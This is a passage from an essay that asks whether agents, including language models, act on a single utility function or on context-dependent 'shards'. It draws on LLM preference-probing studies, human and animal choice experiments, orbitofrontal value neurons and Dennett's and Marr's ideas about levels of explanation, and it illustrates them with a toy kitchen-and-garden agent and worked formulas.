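Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 each time, but acts under the first instruction and not in the bet. The wording has changed its decision but not its stated belief. That would count against a single utility function over the consequences, as long as the model acts on the probability it states. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also combines models' stated beliefs with utilities estimated from their decisions, and finds that the models fall short of maximizing expected utility. Its method describes only observable behaviour, so it can't identify the mechanism responsible.

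Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. They found a direction in the activations that tracked the models' preferences as prompts and situations changed. Adding or subtracting this direction in Gemma changed its choices, which shows that the direction has a causal effect on them.

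They also told the models to play different characters. A probe trained on the usual helpful assistant could predict and steer the choices of an evil character whose preferences tended to be the opposite. The characters therefore share at least part of the machinery that represents how attractive a task is.

This resembles the shard formula in that the context changes the ranking, and the older account in that a shared internal signal helps determine the choice. The two are compatible because, in the formula, the agent adds up its shards' bids. A probe might therefore find the total without showing whether one function or several shards produced it. To find out, researchers would have to look at earlier steps in the computation and test whether they can remove one influence without affecting the others.

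Training offers another way to separate the accounts. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. After training, the model picked its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time when it could answer freely, compared with 36.6 per cent before. The new preferences carried over to free answers almost as well as the old ones had, but the experiment didn't tie them to any particular cue.

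Researchers could test shard theory with two copies of the same model. They would reward one copy for choosing translation over proofreading when the request followed a software log, and the other for making the same choice when the request followed a recipe. They would then offer both copies the same two tasks after logs, recipes and something new, such as a bus timetable. If training simply raised the value of translation, both copies should prefer it in all three contexts. If training built shards, each copy should prefer translation most strongly after the kind of text that preceded its rewarded choices, and should translate more carefully there too.

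## Evidence from human and animal choice

Psychologists and economists have long tested whether people's choices fit a single utility function. People often reverse a preference when the question or the list of options changes. Yet when someone makes many similar choices in one sitting, a utility function usually describes those choices fairly well. Both findings matter for shard theory, which Pope and Turner first proposed as an account of human values.

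### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

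Suppose a student chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but her lowest selling price is $4 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. Her prices imply that she prefers the long shot, so no utility function over money fits both her choice and her prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct a preference when asked for one rather than consult an internal value function, as Hayden and Niv (2021) recount in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*.

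A shard theorist could add that bargaining has taught people to ask for a price near the top prize. But a question about dollars may draw attention to the dollar amounts, which would produce the reversal without any particular history of reinforcement.

Preferences can also reverse when an option is removed. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) show how this happens to someone who only ranks the options on each feature and counts the wins. In their example, three apartments rank as follows.

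| Features | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | A | B | C |
| Rent, parking | B | C | A |
| Size, decoration | C | A | B |

With all three available, A wins because it comes first on three features, while B and C come first on two each. Without B, C wins by four features to three, beating A on rent, parking, size and decoration.

Walasek and Brown think people rely on rankings because they have no common scale for different kinds of value. A university can compare two applicants as researchers, by their citations, or as teachers, by their students' ratings. But on this view it has no further scale for weighing better ratings against fewer citations. People choose by whichever kind of value is relevant at the time, and reverse their preferences when that changes.

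This is close to what shard theory claims about behaviour, but it conflicts with the scoring formula, in which a strong bid for one kind of value can outweigh a weak bid for another. If Walasek and Brown are right, people often can't make that trade-off even within a single context.

### How far choices are from maximizing a utility function

Economists test for a utility function by giving people a budget and changing the prices. Suppose Eve has €10 a day to spend on juice and buns. On Monday a juice costs €1 and a bun €2, and she buys two juices and four buns. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four juices and two buns.

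On Monday she could have had Tuesday's basket for €8, so her choice suggests that she prefers Monday's basket. But on Tuesday she could have had Monday's basket for €8, which suggests the opposite. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of such choices fits some utility function that always favours having more if and only if the choices contain no such contradiction, either between two baskets or in a longer cycle through several.

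Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. Suppose a choice counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket costs less than some fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradictions remain. For Eve it is 0.8, because at that level neither €8 basket counts as a rejected alternative. Judged by her own choices, she spent €10 on a basket no better than one she could have bought for €8.

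In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published a test of more than a thousand Dutch adults. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, at changing exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out and that the two were equally likely. The average consistency index was about 0.88, and many people scored close to 1.

These results rule out the idea that people's preferences are mostly noise. They are weaker evidence against shards, as are the language models' rankings of outcomes, because the task and the setting stayed the same.

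A high score doesn't show that the person calculated any utilities either. Someone who always spends half her money on juice and half on buns scores 1, because her purchases maximize log(juice) + log(buns). This function correctly predicts what she will buy at new prices, although she only divides her money by two.

### Preferences that experimenters taught

Neither Lichtenstein and Slovic nor Choi and colleagues knew how their subjects had acquired their preferences. In a 2015 experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people new preferences. People learned which of two options was more likely to win money, and which of two others was less likely to lose it. After each choice, they saw the outcomes of both options in the pair.

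The following numbers illustrate the design.

| Option | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Often wins | Wins €1 three times in four | +€0.75 |
| Seldom wins | Wins €1 once in four | +€0.25 |
| Seldom loses | Loses €1 once in four | −€0.25 |
| Often loses | Loses €1 three times in four | −€0.75 |

The experimenters then asked people to choose between options from different pairs. People tended to pick "seldom loses" over "seldom wins", although on average "seldom loses" costs them money and "seldom wins" makes them money. "Seldom loses" had been the better option in its original pair, while "seldom wins" had been the worse option in its pair.

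Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that people learn what to do in each situation without learning what each option is worth, which is close to shard theory's account of learning. But people might instead store each option's value relative to the average of its pair. That would explain the choice equally well, because in the example "seldom wins" is €0.25 below its pair's average and "seldom loses" is €0.25 above. On either explanation, people weren't using a fixed utility for money.

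In an experiment published in 2004 by Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik, starlings learned about one source of food when they were hungry and another after they had already eaten. When later given a choice between the two, the birds preferred the one they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when choosing.

The birds' preference for the food source they learned about when hungry supports shard theory's claim that preferences depend on past reinforcement, since food presumably rewards a hungry bird more. It doesn't support the claim that a learned influence is most active in conditions like those in which it formed, because the preference persisted when the birds were full. A learned utility function that assigns this source a higher value would also explain their choices.

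### Neurons that track value

Economists usually leave open whether the brain contains anything like a utility function. Milton Friedman compared decision-makers to an expert billiards player who makes shots as if he understood geometry, whether or not he does. Some neuroscientists have looked for something like a utility function in the brain. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that if consistent choices require a single scale of value, one would expect to find that scale somewhere in the nervous system.

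Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded neurons in a region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, then one drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. Some neurons tracked the value of one offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and others tracked the value of the chosen offer. The activity of this last group reflected both the type and amount of juice, consistent with the relative value shown by the monkey's choices.

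The same researchers reported a year later, in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, that some of these neurons respond to an option the same way whatever the alternative is. The Harvard Gazette (2007), in *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics*, illustrated this with a diner whose neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is lobster or salmon. If choices follow values that don't depend on the menu, they can't form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

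However, Hayden and Niv argue that most recordings don't fit this picture. In an earlier experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. When a monkey sees two options one after the other, many neurons respond to the second by encoding the difference in value. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) also found this in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*. These signals could result from a comparison, in which case researchers can't tell from them what the brain compared.

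Neural signals that appear to represent value may represent something else. In one study, researchers could tell from neural activity which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres. But they could have done this even if the brain only distinguished four kinds of picture. Hayden and Niv suggest showing a monkey two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres, in a combination it has never seen. If the neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond as they do to a single picture promising 0.2. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

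The brain may also value options on more than one scale. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019) reports recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys choosing between juices that took more or less effort to get. Some neurons encoded the value of a particular juice, while others encoded the value of whichever option took more effort, or of whichever took less.

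Whether the brain has a common scale is a slightly different question from whether it has shards. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions for behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing send signals to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet calls these signals bids, and they are much like the bids in shard theory. Selecting the strongest bid requires some common measure of strength.

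The two-shard agent likewise has a common scale within each room, because it adds up its shards' bids. Neurons that tracked this total during a juice experiment would look like the value neurons in monkeys. To distinguish the accounts, researchers would have to change a cue unrelated to either juice and check whether the monkey's exchange rate and the neurons' responses change with it.

### Interfering with the value signals

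Electrical stimulation in monkeys suggests that neural signals that track value affect choices. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022), such experiments have shown that the offer values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation there disrupts the comparison of values without altering the values themselves.

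Experiments that switch off the orbitofrontal cortex are less favourable to this view. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no effect on choice from inactivating the medial part. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly.

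In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022), Miller, Botvinick and Brody conclude from experiments on rats that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex affect what the animals learn from rewards but not their immediate choices. The paper's reviewers thought this might not be true in other settings. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of lesions and inactivation as conflicting, and notes that several other brain regions also represent value and influence choices. A 2025 review, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, still lists considerable evidence that neurons in the central orbitofrontal cortex represent value, along with models in which these neurons are sufficient to produce choices.

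Miller, Botvinick and Brody's conclusion resembles what happened in CoinRun, where the character ran past the spot that the network's critic scored highest. Hayden and Niv think the brain may also learn with a critic and an actor. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up giving them weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

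### Children, orders and snacks

Most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of those clothes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner attribute this difference to the situations in which people learned to help, which usually involved someone close by, so a distant child activates the relevant shards only weakly.

This explanation comes after the fact, since the behavior was already well known. A utility function that gives more weight to people nearby also explains it, and so does doubt about whether a donation will reach the child. Shard theory would make a more distinctive prediction about people who learned to help in unusual circumstances. For example, someone who has spent years answering calls on a crisis line should respond more strongly to a frightened voice than a lifeguard does, even if both know the danger is the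 same.

Their second example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter in a lab coat told each participant to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Pope and Turner explain that an authority in the room activates shards for deference more strongly than one on the telephone.

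But openly defying someone is also more unpleasant when he is in the room. Some of Milgram's participants gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered while assuring him over the telephone that they were obeying. A person with one utility function would do this if she wanted both to spare the victim and to avoid a confrontation. The effect of distance therefore isn't distinctive evidence for shard theory, though the lie doesn't refute the theory either, since shards that can plan might settle on it too.

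If someone picks crisps when she is hungry and an apple when she isn't, a utility function that depends on hunger explains both choices. Walasek and Brown don't find such reversals mysterious. Neurons show a similar pattern. According to the 2025 review, orbitofrontal neurons respond less to an odour after the animal has drunk its fill of the juice that goes with it.

Such a utility function depends on how hungry she will be when she eats. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose when they were likely to be hungry and others just after lunch, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

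| | Hungry when choosing | Full when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Probably hungry when the snack arrives | 78% | 56% |
| Probably full when the snack arrives | 42% | 26% |

Expected hunger made the larger difference, 30 to 36 percentage points, as the utility function predicts. Being hungry at the time of choosing added another 16 to 22 points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. In shard theory, hunger activates a food shard, which then influences plans for next week as well as for today.

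A defender of the utility function can reply that hungry people overestimate how hungry they will be next week. One could check this by asking them to predict their hunger before they choose. If people who predict the same hunger still choose differently depending on how hungry they are now, mistaken predictions can't be the whole explanation. That result would support shard theory's claim about origins only if the effect also varied with what people had eaten in the past when hungry.

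When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, one proponent of shard theory replied that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove one of its assumptions, such as the assumption that the brain does reinforcement learning. Different learning histories can produce very different shards, so human examples test the theory only weakly unless someone has controlled the history, as Palminteri and colleagues did for a few options.

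### From people to artificial agents

People are capable agents, but their preferences change with how they are asked, which options they have and how hungry they are. So human-level intelligence doesn't require a single fixed utility function over outcomes. It's also unclear whether lacking one does people much harm. Walasek and Brown report little evidence that incoherent choices make people poorer, less healthy or less happy, and suggest that the relevant goal is usually clear in everyday life. Incoherent choices might do more harm to an artificial agent that trades all day with opponents looking for its mistakes.

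People start with more than a reward circuit, which makes it harder to infer from human evidence how an artificial agent's values form. Pope and Turner's shard theory assumes that the cortex begins with more or less random local connections, but *The heritability of human values* argues that genetic studies of the brain contradict this. The theory could still hold if genes only influence how each region learns, but an artificial network that starts from random weights would lack even that genetic influence.

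People can also deliberately resist a cue, as a dieter does, and they learn a lot by imitation and from being told things. A language model's pretraining on human text is more like these kinds of learning than like a baby learning to reach for juice. A model might therefore make human-like choices because it has learned how people choose, without going through anything like the reinforcement that shaped their preferences.

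Experimenters can adapt the human tests to artificial agents. For example, they could train an agent on Palminteri's winning pair in one room and his losing pair in another, then offer it a choice between "often wins" and "seldom loses" in each room. An agent that has learned how much reward each option gives should choose "often wins" both times. If each room activates the preference learned there, the agent should choose "often wins" in the first room and "seldom loses" in the second.

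## Whether the two accounts are rivals or descriptions at different levels

Filan treated the two accounts as rivals when he introduced his AXRP interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize one coherent utility function or have a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. But both accounts could be true of the same agent if a utility function describes what it does and shards describe how it does it. Udell goes further and regards shards as a compressed form of a utility function. Which view is right depends on how much the balance between an agent's shards shifts from one context to another, and on whether people who attribute a utility function to an agent are describing its behaviour or its thinking.

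### What a till computes and how

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, one states what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and paying in two batches should cost the same as paying all at once. At the algorithmic level, one describes how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. At the implementation level, one describes the wheels or transistors that carry out those steps.

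On this scheme, a utility function belongs at the computational level, shards at the algorithmic level and the network's weights at the level of implementation. The box-pushing agents fit the scheme well. An observer can predict most of what they do by assuming that they want to get boxes onto targets in few moves, while possible routes compete inside them.

Descriptions at different levels have to agree. If a till leaves the last item off every bill, it isn't adding up the bill, even if someone describes its wheels accurately. Similarly, a collection of shards can implement a utility function over outcomes only if the shards' bids produce the same choices as that function. A utility function that counts how often the agent's actions match its policy always meets this condition. But Marr wanted the top-level description to cover both what a system computes and why. This function identifies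 the right action, but the only reason it provides is that the policy prescribes it.

### When the bids add up to one utility function

The scoring formula for the kitchen-and-garden agent, Σ gᵢ(c) × vᵢ(a), makes it possible to work out when the two accounts coincide. Suppose each shard cares only about outcomes, and values an action at the average value of the outcomes it might lead to. If the activations gᵢ are the same in every context, then

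score(a) = Σᵢ gᵢ Σₒ P(o given a) vᵢ(o) = Σₒ P(o given a) [Σᵢ gᵢ vᵢ(o)]

The expression in square brackets gives a single number, U(o), for each outcome. The score is the expected value of U, so the agent maximizes expected utility even though it contains only shards.

The activations may also rise and fall together. If each gᵢ(c) is a fixed weight wᵢ multiplied by the same positive factor k(c), that factor multiplies every score in the context and does not change their ranking. For example, the activations of the juice and friend shards are 0.8 and 0.3 in the kitchen, and might be 0.4 and 0.15 in the living room. The agent still prefers juice in the living room, but if it chooses by softmax, it is less decisive there, drinking juice about 56 per cent of the time instead of 62.

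The converse is nearly true as well. Suppose the agent ranks all lotteries in the same way in contexts c and d, and isn't indifferent between all of them. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, its total scores in the two contexts can differ only in their zero and unit, so for some positive α and some β,

Σ gᵢ(d) vᵢ(o) = α Σ gᵢ(c) vᵢ(o) + β

for every outcome o. Moving everything except β to the left gives

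Σ [gᵢ(d) − α gᵢ(c)] vᵢ(o) = β

If no shard's values are a weighted sum of the other shards' values plus a constant, the equation can hold only if every square bracket is zero, so the activations in d must be α times those in c. Overlapping shards are an exception. If a thirst shard has the same values as a sweet-tooth shard, one can weaken while the other strengthens by the same amount without affecting any choice.

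So unless shards overlap in this way, changing the ratio of their activations always changes some preference, though an observer may not think to test that preference. Suppose the agent can also take some juice to its friend's house, an option that each shard values at 0.7.

| Place | Juice shard's activation | Friend shard's activation | Score of juice | Score of friend | Score of juice with friend |
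|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Living room | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.385 |
| Pantry | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If the only options are juice and the friend, the agent chooses juice in all three places and seems to have one utility function. When the third option is added, the agent chooses differently in the pantry than in the other two places.

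A shard may also favour or oppose an action regardless of its outcome. Suppose the agent can get juice either by asking for it or by pretending to be ill, nobody will find out, and an honesty shard bids against pretending. The outcome is the same either way, so no utility function over outcomes can favour asking. A utility function over histories can, by subtracting a fixed amount for each lie. This rule is short and predicts what the agent will do when it could lie about something else. The honesty shard's activation may be the same in every context, so an agent can lack a utility function over outcomes without being sensitive to context.

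### Betting on an agent in an unfamiliar room

When the ratio does change, the accounts can disagree about new situations, such as a hallway the agent has never visited. If the agent has the same beliefs about its options there as in the kitchen but ranks them differently, the fixed utility function is wrong.

The two accounts can disagree to different degrees. An experimenter could measure, in each of fifty rooms, how many visits to the friend the agent will give up for one juice. If the rate stays between 1.9 and 2.1, a single utility function describes the agent very well. If it ranges from 0.3 to 3, the function will often be wrong about what the agent chooses.

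A description can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) holds that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item. In one of his examples, a printed frame of 900 dots forms five black bars with random specks added. "Five bars, with these exceptions" is shorter than listing all 900 dots, so the bars are a real pattern. Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer errors but must calculate more. Both can get rich, since Jones has time to place more bets, and Dennett regards both patterns as real.

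If Jones and Brown bet on what the two-shard agent will choose, Jones might assume that it wants juice, and Brown that it wants juice in kitchens and company in gardens. Over 100 choices, 85 of them in kitchens, Jones is right 85 times. His description is useful and easy to apply, although it conflicts with Brown's about the other 15 choices. So the accounts can both be worth using even though they make different predictions, much as engineers still use Newton's mechanics although its predictions differ from relativity's.

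But all of Jones's errors occur in gardens. If the agent spends the summer somewhere with four garden choices for every kitchen choice, Jones will be right only a fifth of the time. Dennett thinks that if neither of two observers can find a pattern in his own errors that would improve his theory, there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct. Jones could easily find such a pattern. A developer who tests an AI system in one setting and releases it into another may be making Jones's mistake.

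Dennett also compares predictions at different levels, using the Game of Life. In this computer simulation, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. In principle, one could build an arrangement of about ten trillion cells that plays chess. Someone could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell repeatedly. Asking what a good chess player would do, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, would be far quicker. That prediction can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells damage the arrangement. In Dennett's view, lower-level predictions are the ones to trust when the levels conflict, but they usually take too much work. This suggests using a utility function for everyday prediction and the shards, if anyone can identify them, where mistakes would be serious.

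### Describing behaviour and explaining it

Ngo thinks people often confuse two meanings of "expected utility maximizer". The phrase can be a description of behaviour, which fits any agent, or a claim about how the agent thinks. He raised this in reply to Grace, who had argued that whether a creature is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. Ngo complained that nobody had explained what those internal features would be in a real agent. He pointed out that Grace's own footnote relied on a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes.

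Ngo compared utility to the health points in video games, where a character dies when its points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't show that people have health points. A reader answered that such a number would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought it would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, who has to understand cells and metabolism. He thinks people make the same mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to design an AI. Another researcher hoped to fix the problem by allowing only utility functions that fit some assumptions about cognition. Ngo was doubtful, because early AI researchers had tried to express internal concepts mathematically and failed badly, though he admitted the analogy was loose.

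Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe what people do, and mentalism as the view that they are real states of mind. Some behaviourists believe that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If so, a list of a deterministic agent's shards and a utility function over its histories are not rivals, because they imply the same choices.

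Dietrich and List reject this because a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List also borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is missing. He may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings, or he may like big apples and follow a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit his choices, but they imply different thoughts and may imply different behaviour in other situations.

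If a man takes the smaller apple at dinner, a shard theorist could say that dinner tables activate a politeness shard in him. One test would be to leave him alone at a laid table, certain that nobody will know which apple he took. If he only wants to seem polite, he should take the larger one. A shard that training strengthened at dinner tables might still lead him to take the smaller one. A fixed dislike of greed might do the same, so he would also have to choose an apple alone in an orchard, where no dinner table would activate the shard.

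For mentalists, then, the two accounts can conflict, because "he has a single utility function" is a claim about his mind. But Dietrich and List also reject the idea that discovering a mechanism makes higher-level explanations obsolete. They consider a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. The cat's neurons cause every movement, yet the better explanation is that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. From this explanation we can predict that the cat will go to the living room if its owner lets it smell food there, whereas nobody could predict that by tracking each neuron. By the same reasoning, finding shards inside an agent wouldn't prove that it has no utility function.

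Dietrich and List think we should provisionally accept as real whatever our best theory of decision-making requires, as physicists accept electrons. This principle could support utility functions or shards, depending on which theory works better. Shards are also a high-level description, because "juice shard" is a name for some pattern in a network's weights and activations. It is therefore too simple to say that the utility function describes the agent's behaviour and the shards describe the mechanism behind it.

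### Removing a shard

Sometimes a description that fits all the observed behaviour only restates it. Under Dennett's test of useful prediction, discussed in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), even a thermostat might qualify as having beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that talk of beliefs and desires must unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. "It wants juice" does this for an agent that opens the fridge one day, asks its brother the next and walks to the shop on the third.

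A stricter condition is that the description remains correct when someone changes parts of the mechanism. Researchers who study causation call this causal abstraction. To test for it, they match parts of the high-level description to parts of the mechanism. They then change a part of the mechanism, make the corresponding change in the description, and check whether the description still predicts what happens.

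For example, suppose someone claims that a till keeps a running total. Halfway through scanning a customer's shopping, an engineer finds the part that supposedly holds the total, £7, and replaces its contents with £20 from another customer's bill. If the claim is correct, the final bill should be £13 too high. A till that looked up complete shopping lists in an enormous table would also produce correct bills, but it would have no running total to replace.

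Dennett makes a related point about a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by can read it. Changing its lettering makes little difference. People's beliefs are therefore a real cause of the crowd, as anyone can confirm by changing one thing at a time.

The first example is an agent whose juice shard has an activation of 0.8 and whose friend shard has an activation of 0.3 in every room. Its utility function is 0.8 times the juice shard's value plus 0.3 times the friend shard's value. If a researcher removes the friend shard, deleting the second term correctly predicts the new scores: 0.8 for juice, 0 for the friend, and 0.56 for taking juice to the friend. The utility function therefore passes the test when it is written as two terms. A list of only the original utilities (0.8, 0.3 and 0.77) doesn't predict the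 new scores, because nothing in it corresponds to the friend shard.

The utility function that counts matches does worse. For the kitchen-and-garden agent, it awards a point for visiting the friend in the garden. After the researcher removes the friend shard, the agent drinks juice there instead, because juice scores 0.2 and visiting the friend now scores 0. The old function therefore predicts the wrong action, and the researcher can correct it only by observing the altered agent and writing down its new policy.

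The shard account has to pass the same kind of test. In the table below, the researcher copies one shard's activation from a garden run into a kitchen run, or removes a shard.

| Room and change | Score of juice | Score of friend | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no change | 0.8 | 0.3 | Juice |
| Kitchen, friend shard's activation from the garden | 0.8 | 0.6 | Juice |
| Kitchen, juice shard's activation from the garden | 0.2 | 0.3 | Friend |
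| Garden, no change | 0.2 | 0.6 | Friend |
| Garden, friend shard removed | 0.2 | 0 | Juice |

The second and third rows are a good test because they are hard to guess from watching the agent. The formula predicts that strengthening the friend shard to its garden level would not change the choice in the kitchen, but weakening the juice shard to its garden level would. Another agent might behave identically in ordinary circumstances but have a single switch that registers the room and selects one of two complete rankings. Its choice would depend on the switch, and no part of it would control the pull of juice alone. The maze experiments resembled this test, but the channels the researchers changed mostly carried the cheese's position, which any agent looking for cheese would need.

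The same method partly answers Ngo's question about what it would mean for a real agent to maximize expected utility in its thinking. The agent would need to represent how likely an outcome is separately from how much it matters. Suppose a researcher changes the agent's internal estimate of the probability that there is juice behind a door from 0.3 to 0.9. If nothing else behind the door matters to the agent, and we set the utility of finding nothing to zero, the expected utility of opening the door should triple while the utility of juice stays the same.

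No high-level description holds under every change, since cutting the power stops a shard agent and a utility maximizer alike. Researchers therefore have to specify which changes the description should hold under. They also have to limit how complicated the matching between the description and the network can be, because without a limit they may be able to fit very different descriptions to the same network, just as they can fit an unrestricted utility function to any deterministic agent.

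### Shards as a compressed utility function

Udell thinks the two accounts are compatible, because he sees shards as the few terms of a utility function that a brain can hold. A full ordering over possible worlds would be far too large for a brain to store. Even if worlds differed only in the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions, there would be about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the atoms in the observable universe. He concedes that compressing the utility function into shards loses information.

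The size of the ordering explains why an agent would have only a few terms, but not why their strength should vary with context, since a sum with fixed weights takes up no more room. Switching a term off might save effort, however, and it does no harm when the term gives every available option the same value. If none of the options involves juice, for example, the agent makes the same choice whether or not its juice shard is active. A set of shards that switched off only in such cases would be a faithful and efficient version of a utility function over outcomes.

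The kitchen-and-garden agent differs because its friend shard beats its juice shard in the garden even when both options are available. If its shards are a lossy copy of a utility function, it is unclear what the original was, because nothing about the agent determines whether that function ranked juice above or below the friend.

Udell might reply that shards develop toward a utility function. He expects that if shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would roughly maximize a blend of their goals, and he attributes much erratic human behaviour to poor negotiation. He compares moral philosophy to a search for one rule that satisfies each shard in the situations it cares about. But he also holds that the shards don't determine what the rule requires in other situations. Many utility functions would then satisfy the shards equally well, so the shards aren't a compressed version of any single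 function. Given the arguments about reflection, it is also uncertain whether an agent would ever reach such an agreement.

Turner objected to taking an ordering over possible worlds as the starting point. He was also confused by Udell's suggestion that each term corresponds to something the agent picks out of its perceptual input, and asked for an example. Udell explained that shards receive a mess of signals from the eyes and elsewhere, but learn to respond to things like lollipops or human flourishing. An agent that could survey all possible worlds wouldn't need to do this, so he thinks a theory of limited agents has to explain it. Turner thinks shards come first, and that the agent may later construct a utility function to help it decide.

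A single utility function can also explain Udell's best evidence for treating shards as separate parties. He describes someone who turns down a top law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. He finds this mysterious on the standard account, where her utility function is fixed, and natural if her other shards are keeping a selfish one from growing. But as one reader pointed out, an agent with a single utility function also has a reason to avoid anything that would change it, since its future self would then pursue something else.

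### How heuristics become an agent

Ngo denies that shard theory is a theory because he thinks it restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, namely that a neural network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Another reader thought shards would not surprise people familiar with reinforcement learning, because shards are what the parts of a learned value function look like in detail.

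Turner replied that he takes the usual assumption to describe a collection of shallow statistical rules. Shard theory, as he sees it, is about how heuristics link up until they amount to intelligence, and the order in which they develop. This makes the theory more specific, because it ties each heuristic to situations like those in which it was reinforced, but that prediction remains vague until someone can measure how similar two situations are.

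Ngo also thinks shard theorists neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He would prefer a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into subagents, which combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed ones. He traces this idea to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Pope and Turner had written that shards are not full subagents, and that most of them optimize only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo thinks they were so determined to refute the idea of a rational utility maximizer that they overlooked how one might arise.

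Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, regards shard theory as an improvement both on treating an AI as a bag of heuristics and on treating it as a rational agent. People had long expected AI systems to start as crude heuristics and end as rational agents, without knowing what would happen in between. But he complains that shard theory has each shard go through the same unexplained transition.

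The scoring formula can make this puzzle more precise. A shard may consist of smaller parts, or subshards, so its value for an action can itself be a sum of their bids:

vᵢ(a) = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(c) × uᵢⱼ(a)

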